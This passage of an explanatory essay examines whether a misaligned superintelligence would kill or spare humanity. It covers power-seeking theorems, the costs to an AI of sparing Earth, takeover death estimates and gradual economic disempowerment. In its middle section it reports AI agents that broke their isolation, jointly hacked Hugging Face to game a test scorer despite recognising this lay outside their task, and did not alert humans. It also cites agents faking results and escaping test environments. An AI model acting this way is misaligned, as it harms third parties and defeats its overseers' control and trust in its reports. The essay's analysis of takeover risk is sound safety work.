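But most real choices open some options and close others, and there may be no fact about which choice gives more power. Tarsney's proof uses an example with four outcomes. In one position, the agent has a veto that can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. In the other, it has a boost that can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

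An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the veto, because the veto guarantees an outcome it likes, while the boost gives it a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome, compared with 1/3 under the veto. We can't predict the choice without knowing which sort of agent is choosing, and calling one of the positions more powerful would not help.

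Tarsney thinks the difficulty largely disappears for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power (the ability to bring about almost any outcome), since that power would make almost any goal easier to achieve. The fuel argument is about this kind of agent. If many AI systems were competing and none could hope to dominate, he thinks the thesis may be of little use for predicting their behavior.

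He also points out that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever another suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. People and machines with different goals would be less willing to go along with each other, and they couldn't both use the same sunlight.

Even a proof that most agents seek power would not show how much they seek. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that many agents would pursue some power from the claim that they would pursue enough to permanently disempower humanity. Most people sometimes pursue money, but very few would ruin everyone else to get it. The stronger claim requires an agent whose goals have no limit and which has little else to lose. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser fits that description, but the theorems don't show that developers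 will build one.

### Whether it would be indifferent

The theorems' assumption of random goals also fits badly with the premise of indifference. A machine with random desires about the future would almost never be exactly indifferent to human survival. About half of such machines would prefer a given world with people in it to one without, and the rest would prefer the reverse. Exact indifference is more natural in a machine that cares about something narrow, such as paperclips.

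The claim that an AI would be indifferent usually rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any final goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* connects the thesis with David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and cannot produce one on its own. On this view, a superintelligence with a silly goal would be very good at achieving it and would not give it up on reflection.

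Mark Waser disagrees, arguing that intelligent systems would be drawn towards ethics because cooperation is as useful to them as resources are. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that this gives a machine a reason to cooperate only while it benefits from doing so. Waser's argument explains why a superintelligence might behave well towards its equals, but humans would not be among them.

However, orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible. It allows for a superintelligence that doesn't care about people and for one that cares about them a great deal. Whether indifference is likely also depends on how hard it is to give a machine the goals we want. Tarsney treats this as a separate question and says the answer is unclear.

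Today's AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people's survival matters to nearly everyone. Developers then train them to be helpful and avoid causing harm. It would be surprising if none of this affected their goals. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argue that agents built from language models are less risky than other kinds because they are easier to align reliably. People give these agents objectives in ordinary language, so developers do not have to write a goal as a formula and hope that it leaves nothing out.

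Soares doubts that this would be enough. He thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes far more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He illustrates the worry with a parable in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online material for his book with Yudkowsky. In it, a program trained to predict text becomes superintelligent and burns every human and the rest of the biosphere for fuel. It then fills galaxy after galaxy with vaguely human-shaped puppets whose dances satisfy drives it picked up in training.

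The AI in the parable cares about something that resembled people closely enough during training, so it isn't indifferent to everything human. But it later finds more efficient ways to get more of that thing. Similarly, the taste for sweetness that once led humans to ripe fruit now leads them to buy soft drinks. So training on human writing could make strict indifference unlikely without making people safe.

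A parable is not evidence of how often this would happen. Soares and Yudkowsky also argue that most possible minds would not value diverse forms of life, but this argument has the same weakness as the theorems' assumption of random goals, since developers do not choose from all possible minds. They select and train for particular behaviour, with mixed success, and experiments can partly show what they get.

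### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

The best evidence so far about how unrequested goals arise in real systems comes from AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

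OpenAI had given each agent a task from a test of hacking skill. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to break in the required way, and many of the agents had been given one of these. They still aimed for a passing score. They had found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and disqualify them. So they hoped to find out from Hugging Face's private data how the scorer worked.

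Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions to tasks, or other agents' records | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
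| Helping other agents | 21 |

This is roughly what Omohundro would have predicted. The agents broke into a company without being asked to, because it seemed useful for something else, and two-thirds of them were also interested in access that might be useful for many purposes. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting. Their reasoning also started from a mistake. As far as the investigators could tell, the scorer never read the agents' records, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had. An intermediate goal can be dangerous even if it doesn't serve the final goal, as long as the agent thinks it does.

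The agents did not seem to have a drive for self-preservation. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. One reasoned that the sacrifice was rational because its own chance of success was already close to zero. This is consistent with instrumental convergence, which treats survival only as a means to other goals. Instrumental convergence is less useful for explaining why agents spent so much effort helping others when this did nothing for their own tasks. An OpenAI researcher suggested that this came from training, in which agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. If so, the agents' behaviour may reflect how they were trained as much as what is useful for most goals.

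The incident is much weaker evidence for the rest of the fuel argument. The agents were pursuing a test score, and nobody's food or land was at stake. They were far from superintelligent, and for most of them the attack ended when their runs stopped. OpenAI also limited the investigation, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail, and the model they used for it, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack.

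Other evidence suggests the behaviour was not unique. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. We can't turn that count into a rate without knowing how many times agents did as they were told. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot".

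The investigators could read the agents' private reasoning, which contained moral concerns. One agent decided not to join the attack because it was malicious. Another asked the group whether it should email a researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering, or tricking a person into giving access. Unlike the paperclip maker in the valley, these agents gave some weight to the people they might harm.

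That weight was usually too small to change what the agents did. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. One of the Hugging Face agents noted this but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Similarly, an agent in the valley that valued the farms as much as 4 paperclips would still have taken them, because taking them was worth 5.

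## What it would cost an AI to spare humans, and whether it would pay

How much a dominant AI cares about humans matters only in comparison with the share of its eventual resources it would give up by keeping them alive. The main participants in this dispute agree that the share is tiny but disagree about whether an AI would give up even that.

### A billionth or less

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano told Soares that he should estimate how much an AI would gain by killing people. Christiano guessed between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of that gain comes from avoiding delay. An AI that builds industry as fast as it can will wreck the human habitat, so keeping the Earth livable means building more slowly at first. Christiano guessed that this would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

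The expansion of the universe gives a way to turn a delay into a share of resources. A probe that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of waiting shortens that reach by one light year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a year's delay costs

3 × 1/16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

of everything within reach, or one part in 5.5 billion. A month costs one part in 66 billion, which falls inside Christiano's range.

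Christiano compared this with what people spend on things they barely care about. A trillionth of world output is roughly $100 a year, and a billionth is $100,000. Humanity spends far more than that on protecting the environment, and he thought it would also spend more on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that most people don't believe in. A preference this weak would be enough for an AI to spare humans, or to kill them if it preferred them gone. Christiano therefore thought the argument should be about whether an AI would care slightly either way, and that the value of the resources at stake hardly mattered.

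How much an AI would give up also depends on what it spares. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on deaths after an AI takeover, distinguishes three levels. The last column of the table converts his estimates using the rate of one part in 5.5 billion per year.

| What the AI keeps | Greenblatt's estimate of the cost | Equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Earth's environment | Probably under a billionth of its resources | 5.5 years' delay |
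| Living people, if necessary in shelters | Probably under a month's delay | One part in 66 billion |
| Digital copies of people | About a trillionth of its resources | 2 days' delay |

An AI could be willing to spend resources on the shelters but not on preserving the environment. It would then boil the oceans while people lived on indoors. Digital copies would take even fewer resources, because the AI would only need to scan people's brains before it destroyed their bodies. Greenblatt counts a copy as survival if the person consents or would be content with it after thinking it over, and as death otherwise.

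Nearly all of the burden of sparing humans would come at the beginning. At 100 watts each, 8 billion human bodies need 800 gigawatts, about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Growing food takes far more energy than the food contains, but the total would still be trivial for an AI that could use all of the Sun's output.

### The price of sunlight

Optimists who expect an AI to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large have a figure on their side, and it is easy to check. Sunlight spreads over a sphere whose radius d is the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of it:

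πR²/4πd² = (R/2d)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ / 3.0 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would lose one part in 2.2 billion of the energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth.

The number is similar to Christiano's, but it is a share of a much smaller total. He was counting everything the AI could ever reach, which might be 20 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each. The Earth's sunlight is about two parts in 10³¹ of that. Nearly all of what a patient AI with ambitions on that scale would lose by sparing humans comes from the delay at the start, not from the sunlight. The sunlight matters more to an AI that never leaves the solar system.

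Yudkowsky accepts the figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ but rejects the conclusion. In the 2024 MIRI essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he notes that the same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77. Arnault can easily afford to give a stranger $77, but he would need some reason to want to. Even if he gave away his whole fortune in random $77 gifts, he would make only about 2.2 billion of them, far fewer than the number of possible gifts. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their book, by observing that hardly anyone feeds the nearest anthill, although the sugar would cost almost nothing.

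They add that the AI would have to do more than give up the light that passes through the gap. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth, so the AI would have to keep reorganising them to hold the gap in place. The collectors also give off the energy they capture as infrared heat. If they radiated it evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much energy from them as it gets from the Sun today, on top of the sunlight coming through the gap. The AI would have to aim its waste heat elsewhere to avoid overheating the planet.

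Commenters on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* objected to its comparison with Arnault. One estimated that he had given about $100 million to charity, a little under 0.1% of his wealth and more than a million times the share in question. Another proposed a different analogy. Suppose Arnault seizes your company, which makes $77 a year, and builds it into one that makes $170 billion a year. You ask for your $77 back as a pension so that you don't starve. Most people would expect him to agree.

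The pension is a better analogy in one respect, because people would be asking to keep something they already have. But the analogy works because Arnault is human and would probably feel some sympathy or obligation, and the dispute is about whether an AI would feel anything similar. Another reader answered that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that humans seem like a special cause mainly to other humans.

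Yudkowsky says that in his essay he argues only against the claim that an AI would spare humans because the solar system is large. If an AI did care about people, he writes, the solar system wouldn't need to be large, because a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth would be enough to keep everyone alive. So he and Christiano agree that an AI would need some motive to spare humans, even if doing so took few resources. They disagree about how likely an AI is to have that motive.

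### Would an AI care slightly?

Christiano argues from humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed. Humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, and he thinks they would collectively devote well over a millionth of their resources to it. Anyone confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth has to explain why it would be a million times less kind. Christiano doesn't see what the explanation could be, since developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for seeming kind. He could understand someone giving a 50% chance that an AI would care slightly about humans, but not a 10% chance.

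Humans are a mixed precedent, however. They kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, mostly chickens. Christiano answers that people kill animals when it helps them get something else they want, and would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain. That is probably true, but it makes the precedent reassuring only if an AI would give up as little by sparing humans as he thinks.

Yudkowsky and Soares raise another objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They think an AI could care about people in many ways, few of which would be good for people. It might grant every wish that fits within a small budget, including a wish for the end of the world. It might hold humanity to the moral views of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes. Its other preferences would also interfere with its care for people.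 An AI that loved humanity might still want to alter people, much as a person who loves nature might want to remove the parasites from it.

In several of these outcomes people live badly rather than die, so the list is a stronger argument against a good future than against survival. But Greenblatt counts changing someone into a very different person without their consent as death, so some of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases would be fatal by his definition. A reader in the sunlight discussion raised a worse possibility, asking why an AI that had picked up a trillionth part of kindness from humans could not also have picked up a trillionth part of enjoyment in watching its enemies suffer.

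### Slight care and a slight share

Even an AI's concern for humans might be too weak to save them, because a tiny share of the universe is still an enormous amount. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units for each star it can use. This AI does care about people, since killing 8 billion of them would be as bad for it as losing 8 million stars. The reader expected it to slow its expansion to keep people alive.

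But if 20 billion galaxies are reachable at first, a year's delay puts about 3.6 of them out of reach, along with some 360 billion stars. At that rate, an AI willing to lose at most 8 million stars to save people would let them die if moving them to safety delayed it by more than about 12 minutes.

Other readers make the objection more general, arguing that a weak preference normally loses to a stronger one every time, unless something like a taste for variety gives it a share. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of his fruit budget on apples.

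Greenblatt replied that he was not assuming a taste for variety. He uses "slight care" to mean being willing to give up something like a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. He thinks this is a natural way to care, since even fairly utilitarian people would not wipe out a planet of aliens to gain one more galaxy. He concedes that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would not share this reluctance.

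The reply is consistent, but it makes Greenblatt's estimate harder to accept. A high probability would be easy to defend if slight care meant only that the AI would prefer, other things being equal, that humans exist. But his estimate requires the AI to have a preference that grows with its wealth, or someone to compensate it for sparing humans. Human behaviour is some evidence that such preferences exist, but nobody has tested them with stakes as large as a galaxy.

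### Payment from elsewhere

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them in exchange for something. What humans could offer depends on the value of their labour and property, but Greenblatt is thinking mostly of offers from other powers. About 60% of his hope that an AI would be slightly motivated to spare humans has rested on such offers, and 40% on the AI's own preferences.

Aliens are the simplest example of someone who might reward an AI for sparing humans. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues that even a misaligned AI has a reason to preserve humanity if it thinks there is a real chance that aliens, their AIs or the operators of a simulation will judge or reward its behaviour. Soares grants that an AI might store copies of human minds and sell them to aliens, but he says most people would still call that death, and he thinks we shouldn't rely on it.

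David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) proposes that, in possible futures where humanity solves the alignment problem and settles much of the universe, people run very convincing simulations of societies that are about to build AGI. If a misaligned AI takes over inside a simulation but leaves people free on Earth and permanently commits itself to not harming them, the operators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before making the commitment, it gets at best a server to run on.

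A misaligned AI in the real world can't tell which case it is in. Let q be the chance that it is in a simulation. Sparing the Earth gains it ten planets with probability q and costs it one planet otherwise, so it should spare the Earth if

10q > 1 − q

which means a q above about 9%. This is a form of acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each act on what they expect the other to do.

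Matolcsi's proposed reward of ten planets is probably too small. He counts the Earth as the AI's only loss, but on Greenblatt's account most of the loss comes from delay, and a month's delay loses it about 30 billion stars. An AI that valued every star equally would not accept that loss for ten planets. If q were 50%, the operators would have to offer it about a third of a galaxy. A civilisation with billions of galaxies could give up that much, so the scheme could still work.

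Matolcsi also answers objections that Soares raised in an earlier discussion. Soares suspects that humanity's failure is already almost certain. If success would take 75 lucky coin flips, its probability is about 1 in 4 × 10²², so small that the survivors could not secure a single star for the losers even by offering everything they had. Matolcsi thinks the odds are nowhere near that bad, and says they should be measured from much earlier in history, when more could still have gone differently. Soares also thinks the survivors might find better uses for their planets. Matolcsi replies that a few willing people would be enough, and promises to be one of them.

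It is hard to give the scheme much weight either way. It works only if the AI takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation and expects the operators to want humans left alone. The AI could equally imagine operators who reward something else, and no current experiment can show what a superintelligence would conclude.

### Why it might refuse to pay

Some AIs would refuse to spare humans even if they cared about people or expected compensation. One reason is impatience. The figure of one part in 66 billion is for an AI that values a star just as much however late it gets it. If the AI instead discounted the future by 5% a year, as a human investor might, it would lose 0.4% of everything it valued by waiting a month, which is nearly 300 million times as much. To lose less than a millionth, it would have to discount by less than 0.0012% a year. Greenblatt points out that an impatient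 AI would also gain less from seizing power, since much of the benefit comes late, and would be more willing to make a deal with people instead.

An AI with a rival would give up even more by sparing humans. Suppose two AIs are equally strong, double their industry every month, and will eventually divide space in proportion to their size. If one waits a month to build shelters, it ends up half the size of the other and gets a third of the territory instead of half. It loses a third of what it would have had, about 22 billion times what an AI with no competitors would lose. If both waited, neither would fall behind the other, so an enforceable agreement to wait would reduce the loss again.

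Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage too quickly for a long struggle over resources. If Christiano is right, one drawback of a slow takeoff is that it gives more developers time to build AIs that could become rivals.

An AI that has already won would have only a weak reason to kill people to stop them from interfering. Guarding every person with ten one-kilowatt robots would take 80 terawatts, which is four times the world's present energy use but only about two parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output. Soares's claim that killing people is easier than policing them may be true, but the difference may not matter much to an AI with the resources of a star.

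Sparing humans is riskier for an AI that is still fighting for control. A weak AI might release a pandemic because it had no safer way to win, or carry out threats to make governments back down. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. But mass killing would provoke resistance, and an AI that still needed human allies would have a reason to avoid it.

Finally, the AI might never get round to sparing humans. People and organisations seldom do a good job on priorities that are tiny and unlike the rest of their work. Greenblatt thinks this is possible for AIs but unlikely.

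### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt combined these considerations into an estimate in 2025. It is conditional on misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, so it says nothing about how likely that is. He starts with deaths from industrial expansion:

1. There is an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motivation to keep people alive, whether from their own preferences or from payment.
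2. There is a 20% chance that a slight motivation is not enough, because of impatience, rivalry or failure to act on it. That leaves 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70%, in which it exists and suffices.
3. There is perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motivation, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. This lowers the 20% in the second step to 15%, and 0.85 × 0.85 is 72%.
4. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly at all, which raises the figure to about 75%.

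In the remaining 25% of cases, industry kills a large part of humanity, and in 15% it kills everyone. Greenblatt then adds deaths from the takeover itself and from active hostility. He gives no average death toll for hostility, so the table uses an assumed death toll of three-quarters of people when hostility causes mass death short of extinction.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
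| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 29% |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% |
| Active hostility | 4% | 7% |
| All three | 22% | 50% |

The last row combines the causes as if they were independent, by multiplying the chances of avoiding each one and subtracting the product from 1. This gives 1 − 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96 ≈ 22% for extinction and 1 − 0.71 × 0.75 × 0.93 ≈ 50% for deaths. Greenblatt's own totals are close to these, at about 25% and 50%.

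The inputs are much less secure. He says that without any motivation to spare people, AIs with all the power would end up killing everyone. On that basis, the 15% chance of no motivation accounts for all of his 15% for extinction through industry. If p is the chance of at least a slight motivation, and the other inputs stay the same, then

chance of extinction ≈ 1 − 0.91p

average share killed ≈ 1 − 0.58p

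| Chance of slight motivation | Chance of extinction | Average share killed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 13% | 45% |
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 54% | 71% |
| 10% | 91% | 94% |

The last row reflects the view of a reader who accepted the structure of the argument but said he could not honestly put the chance above 10 to 15%. Greenblatt also became less optimistic in later discussion and raised his figure for extinction through industry, or something close to it, from 15% to about 25%. That change brings the overall chance of extinction to about 32%.

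An AI that cared slightly about humans would reduce the chance of extinction much more than the number of deaths. Even if AI were certain to care this much, about 42% of people would still die on average, largely because a quarter of all people would die in the takeover. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people would not accept losing a war to spare them.

All of these numbers are judgements, since nobody has observed a takeover and no experiment has produced the 85%. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), someone says that people who offer probabilities of doom are "just giving you their gut feeling". The arithmetic still helps show which guesses matter, and here changing one guess about an AI's motives can move the estimated chance of extinction from about one in eight to nine in ten.

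### Survival without control

The survivors in these estimates have lost control of their future to misaligned AIs, which hold effectively all the power. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes how this could last. Once an AI is far enough ahead, it could guarantee humanity's survival using very little of what it has, and it might want to for the same reason that people probably wouldn't want to exterminate a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. But humanity would get only the resources the AI had set aside for it.

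Yudkowsky and Soares would count this as a catastrophe even if everyone in the reserve were happy, because humanity could have filled the stars with life. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the exchange between Soares and Christiano, objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families are killed than about who gets the galaxies. For those people a reserve is far better than extinction, so a warning that treats the two as the same will mislead them.

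A reserve for humans would also be safe only while the AI gave up little by keeping it. An AI that set aside a billionth of its resources for people in peacetime might choose differently if it later met a rival and the same land or energy could decide a war.

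## How a gradual transition can end with humans losing their livelihood

Humans could come to depend on such a reserve even if no AI ever seized power. Most households live by selling their work, and the rest live on property, state payments or relatives who earn. If machines gradually took over the work, people would lose their wages first and then need property or public support to stay alive. Firms and governments could bring this about through lawful decisions that each seemed sensible at the time.

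### Human hands and machine managers

Even an AI that could do all mental work would at first need people. Miners, electricians, lorry drivers and chip factory technicians help keep data centres running, and an AI that let them starve would soon run short of power and spare parts. *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, mentions a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein in which AIs pay people to do such work. As long as AIs needed them, manual workers would be safe and might be in great demand.

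In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought expect AI to direct human workers before there are enough robots to replace them. They think this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robot factories that build more robot factories would follow.

A good AI manager could give every worker the knowledge of the best ones, so the gain depends on how much better the best are. One reader passed on an objection from David Manheim, who thinks Hadshar and Davidson relied too heavily on a normal distribution of worker quality. If the average worker makes 100 parts a day, with a standard deviation of 30, then under a normal distribution the best worker in a thousand makes about 190. With a fatter tail, that worker might make 1,000, and spreading their methods would bring a much larger gain. But an AI talking into a worker's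 earpiece can pass on only some of what makes the best workers good, such as a mechanic's knowledge of which valve to check, and not physical skills such as steady hands.

A crude form of this arrangement appeared in February 2026, when software engineer Alexander Liteplo and co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* explains that people list their skills and location, and agents find them through a software interface and pay them in cryptocurrency when the job is done. One agent offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it. According to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, another agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

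RentAHuman had far more people willing to work than employers. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported the site's claim of more than 81,000 registered workers and around 80 active agents, or roughly 1,000 people for each agent. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, described the site's success in October as symbolic for now. By December it was advertising more than 787,000 profiles, but the number of profiles is a poor measure of how much work there is.

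AI agents are not yet good managers either. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the start-up Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude, $100,000 and a San Francisco shop with human staff. About four months later, Luna was down $62,000. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop.

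Luna, an AI store manager, eventually recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had forgotten the policy it had written itself, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. The staff seem to have had little trouble taking instructions from software, but one said she had to "boss the boss".

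How long a more capable AI would need humans for physical work depends on how quickly it could get robots. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates this from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The paper assumes that AI can do all human mental work, and can therefore control robots, and that production otherwise uses the methods of American industry in 2017. If machines did all the work and the economy reinvested as much as it could, physical output would double roughly every year. Doubling now takes decades, largely because new factories are useless without workers to staff them.

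Growth would be slower at the start because hardly any robots would exist yet. In Binder's projection, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Investors would compete for construction workers and machinery, so he thinks more people might go to work in factories during the boom.

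Some tasks might resist automation, but Binder doesn't expect them to hold growth back for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining task. Even if Binder is several times too optimistic, AI would need human labour for decades at most.

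### Whether comparative advantage would keep people in work

People could still have work even if machines did everything better. In the nineteenth century, the economist David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. They gain when each specializes in the goods it can make while giving up less of other goods than its partner would, which economists call its comparative advantage.

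Suppose a robot can make 100 machine parts or 20 meals in an hour, while a person can make one part or two meals. Each meal the robot cooks means five fewer parts, while each meal the person cooks means only half a part fewer. If they trade at two parts per meal, the person gets four parts for an hour's cooking instead of making one, and the robot's owner gets a meal for two parts instead of five. Both would still gain if the robot were a million times faster at both jobs.

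The theorem is correct, but it guarantees only that the person does better by trading than by not trading. The wage may still be too low to pay for food. The good terms in the example also depend on robots being scarce. The owner buys meals because an hour of cooking would take his robot away from making parts. If he can cheaply build a second robot to do the cooking, he has no reason to pay a person more than that robot would cost.

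Human wages could fall very low. Binder thinks a humanoid robot should cost tens of thousands of dollars. At $30,000, a robot that worked around the clock in place of people earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If it lasted five years, it would cost about 70 cents an hour plus electricity. Nobody would pay a person much more than that for the same work, unless customers wanted a human to do it, as they might with babysitting or singing. At 70 cents an hour, a person working 2,000 hours a year would earn $1,400.

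### When solar panels outbid farmers

Whether anyone could live on $1,400 depends on the price of food, and so on the price of land. About 2,000 square metres of cropland feed one person, which is also roughly the world's average per head. The food supplies about 0.1 kilowatts. Solar panels on the same land would yield about 20 kilowatts of electricity, or 200 times as much, at the 10 watts per square metre that a solar farm might average over a year. (Panels with no gaps between them would yield more than three times that in average sunlight.)

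If each AI worker needed one kilowatt, the panels could run 20 of them day and night, doing about 175,000 hours of work a year. If a person works 2,000 hours a year, each hour would have to be worth nearly 90 times as much as an AI worker's to justify using the land for his food.

The cost of the panels is one reason they have not already replaced wheat. The table is based on four assumptions: supplying the 20 kilowatts takes panels with a peak output of 100 kilowatts, the panels last 25 years, financing costs 7% a year, and electricity sells for 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

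| Cost of the panels | Cost per year | Electricity sales per year | Left to pay for the land |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 (roughly today's) | $8,600 | $8,800 | $200 |
| $50,000 | $4,300 | $8,800 | $4,500 |
| $10,000 | $900 | $8,800 | $7,900 |

If robots cut the cost of solar panels by 90%, the land that feeds one person could rent for $7,900 a year, more than five times what that person could earn competing with a robot. A landowner who rented to the highest bidder would then choose the solar company, and the person could lose his source of food without anyone wanting him dead or taking anything from him.

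This calculation assumes electricity stays at 5 cents. Covering all the world's cropland with solar farms would yield about 160 terawatts, eight times the energy the world now uses, and today nobody would buy that much. A machine economy that doubled every year would need that much within three years. Deserts are sunnier and cheaper than farmland, so the machines would probably use those first. If a fifth of the world's land were empty desert, solar farms there could support about four doublings of energy use.

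A better reply is that the technology that makes farmland too expensive might also let people eat without it. Some microbes can make protein using hydrogen, which electricity can extract from water. If a fifth of the electricity ended up as food energy, feeding one person would take half a kilowatt of continuous power, or the output of 50 square metres of solar farm. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $220 a year, which even someone earning $1,400 a year could afford. They could no longer afford it if AI's demand raised the price of electricity tenfold, or if cheaper robots lowered the wage to 7 cents an hour.

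### The horse

Machines at first made horses more useful, then replaced them. Binder recalls that Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed input-output analysis, expected the same to happen to human workers. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, partly because railways brought more goods to stations and horses hauled them the rest of the way. The total peaked at about 26 million around 1915, then fell to about 3 million by 1960 as tractors and lorries took over their work.

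At the peak, about a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules. Once tractors could do their work, that land was worth more for growing food for people. Horses could still pull a plough as well as ever, but comparative advantage did not save them because their work was now worth less than the oats they ate.

The comparison with horses works well for wages but much less well for what happens after work loses its value. Horses owned no land, bought nothing, and could not vote or strike. Farmers decided how many to breed, and the economy had never existed to satisfy horses. Humans would enter the transition owning nearly everything and running every government. A person whose work has become worthless can still live well on rent or a pension, so what happens to humans depends on whether their property and political rights would outlast the value of their work.

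### Societies that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that those rights might not last. It gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot work without people, so even a selfish ruler or company has to keep enough of them alive and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more and is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society that could work without people.

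If AI replaced people in most roles, that dependence would end. Competition would push firms and governments to make the change, since those that kept human workers and decision-makers would lose to those that replaced them. This could happen even if no AI were misaligned or sought power, and each did exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of control, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs.

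| System | Why it serves people now | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | People do most of the work and spend the wages | People get richer while AI makes a growing share of economic decisions | AI outbids people for land and energy, and firms stop supplying some necessities |
| Culture | Ideas spread through people, so the most harmful ones tend to die out with their hosts | Human culture flourishes but has little influence | AI systems spread ideas that harm people |
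| State | It needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials | People still vote, but AI does most of the governing | The state treats people as a threat or a nuisance |

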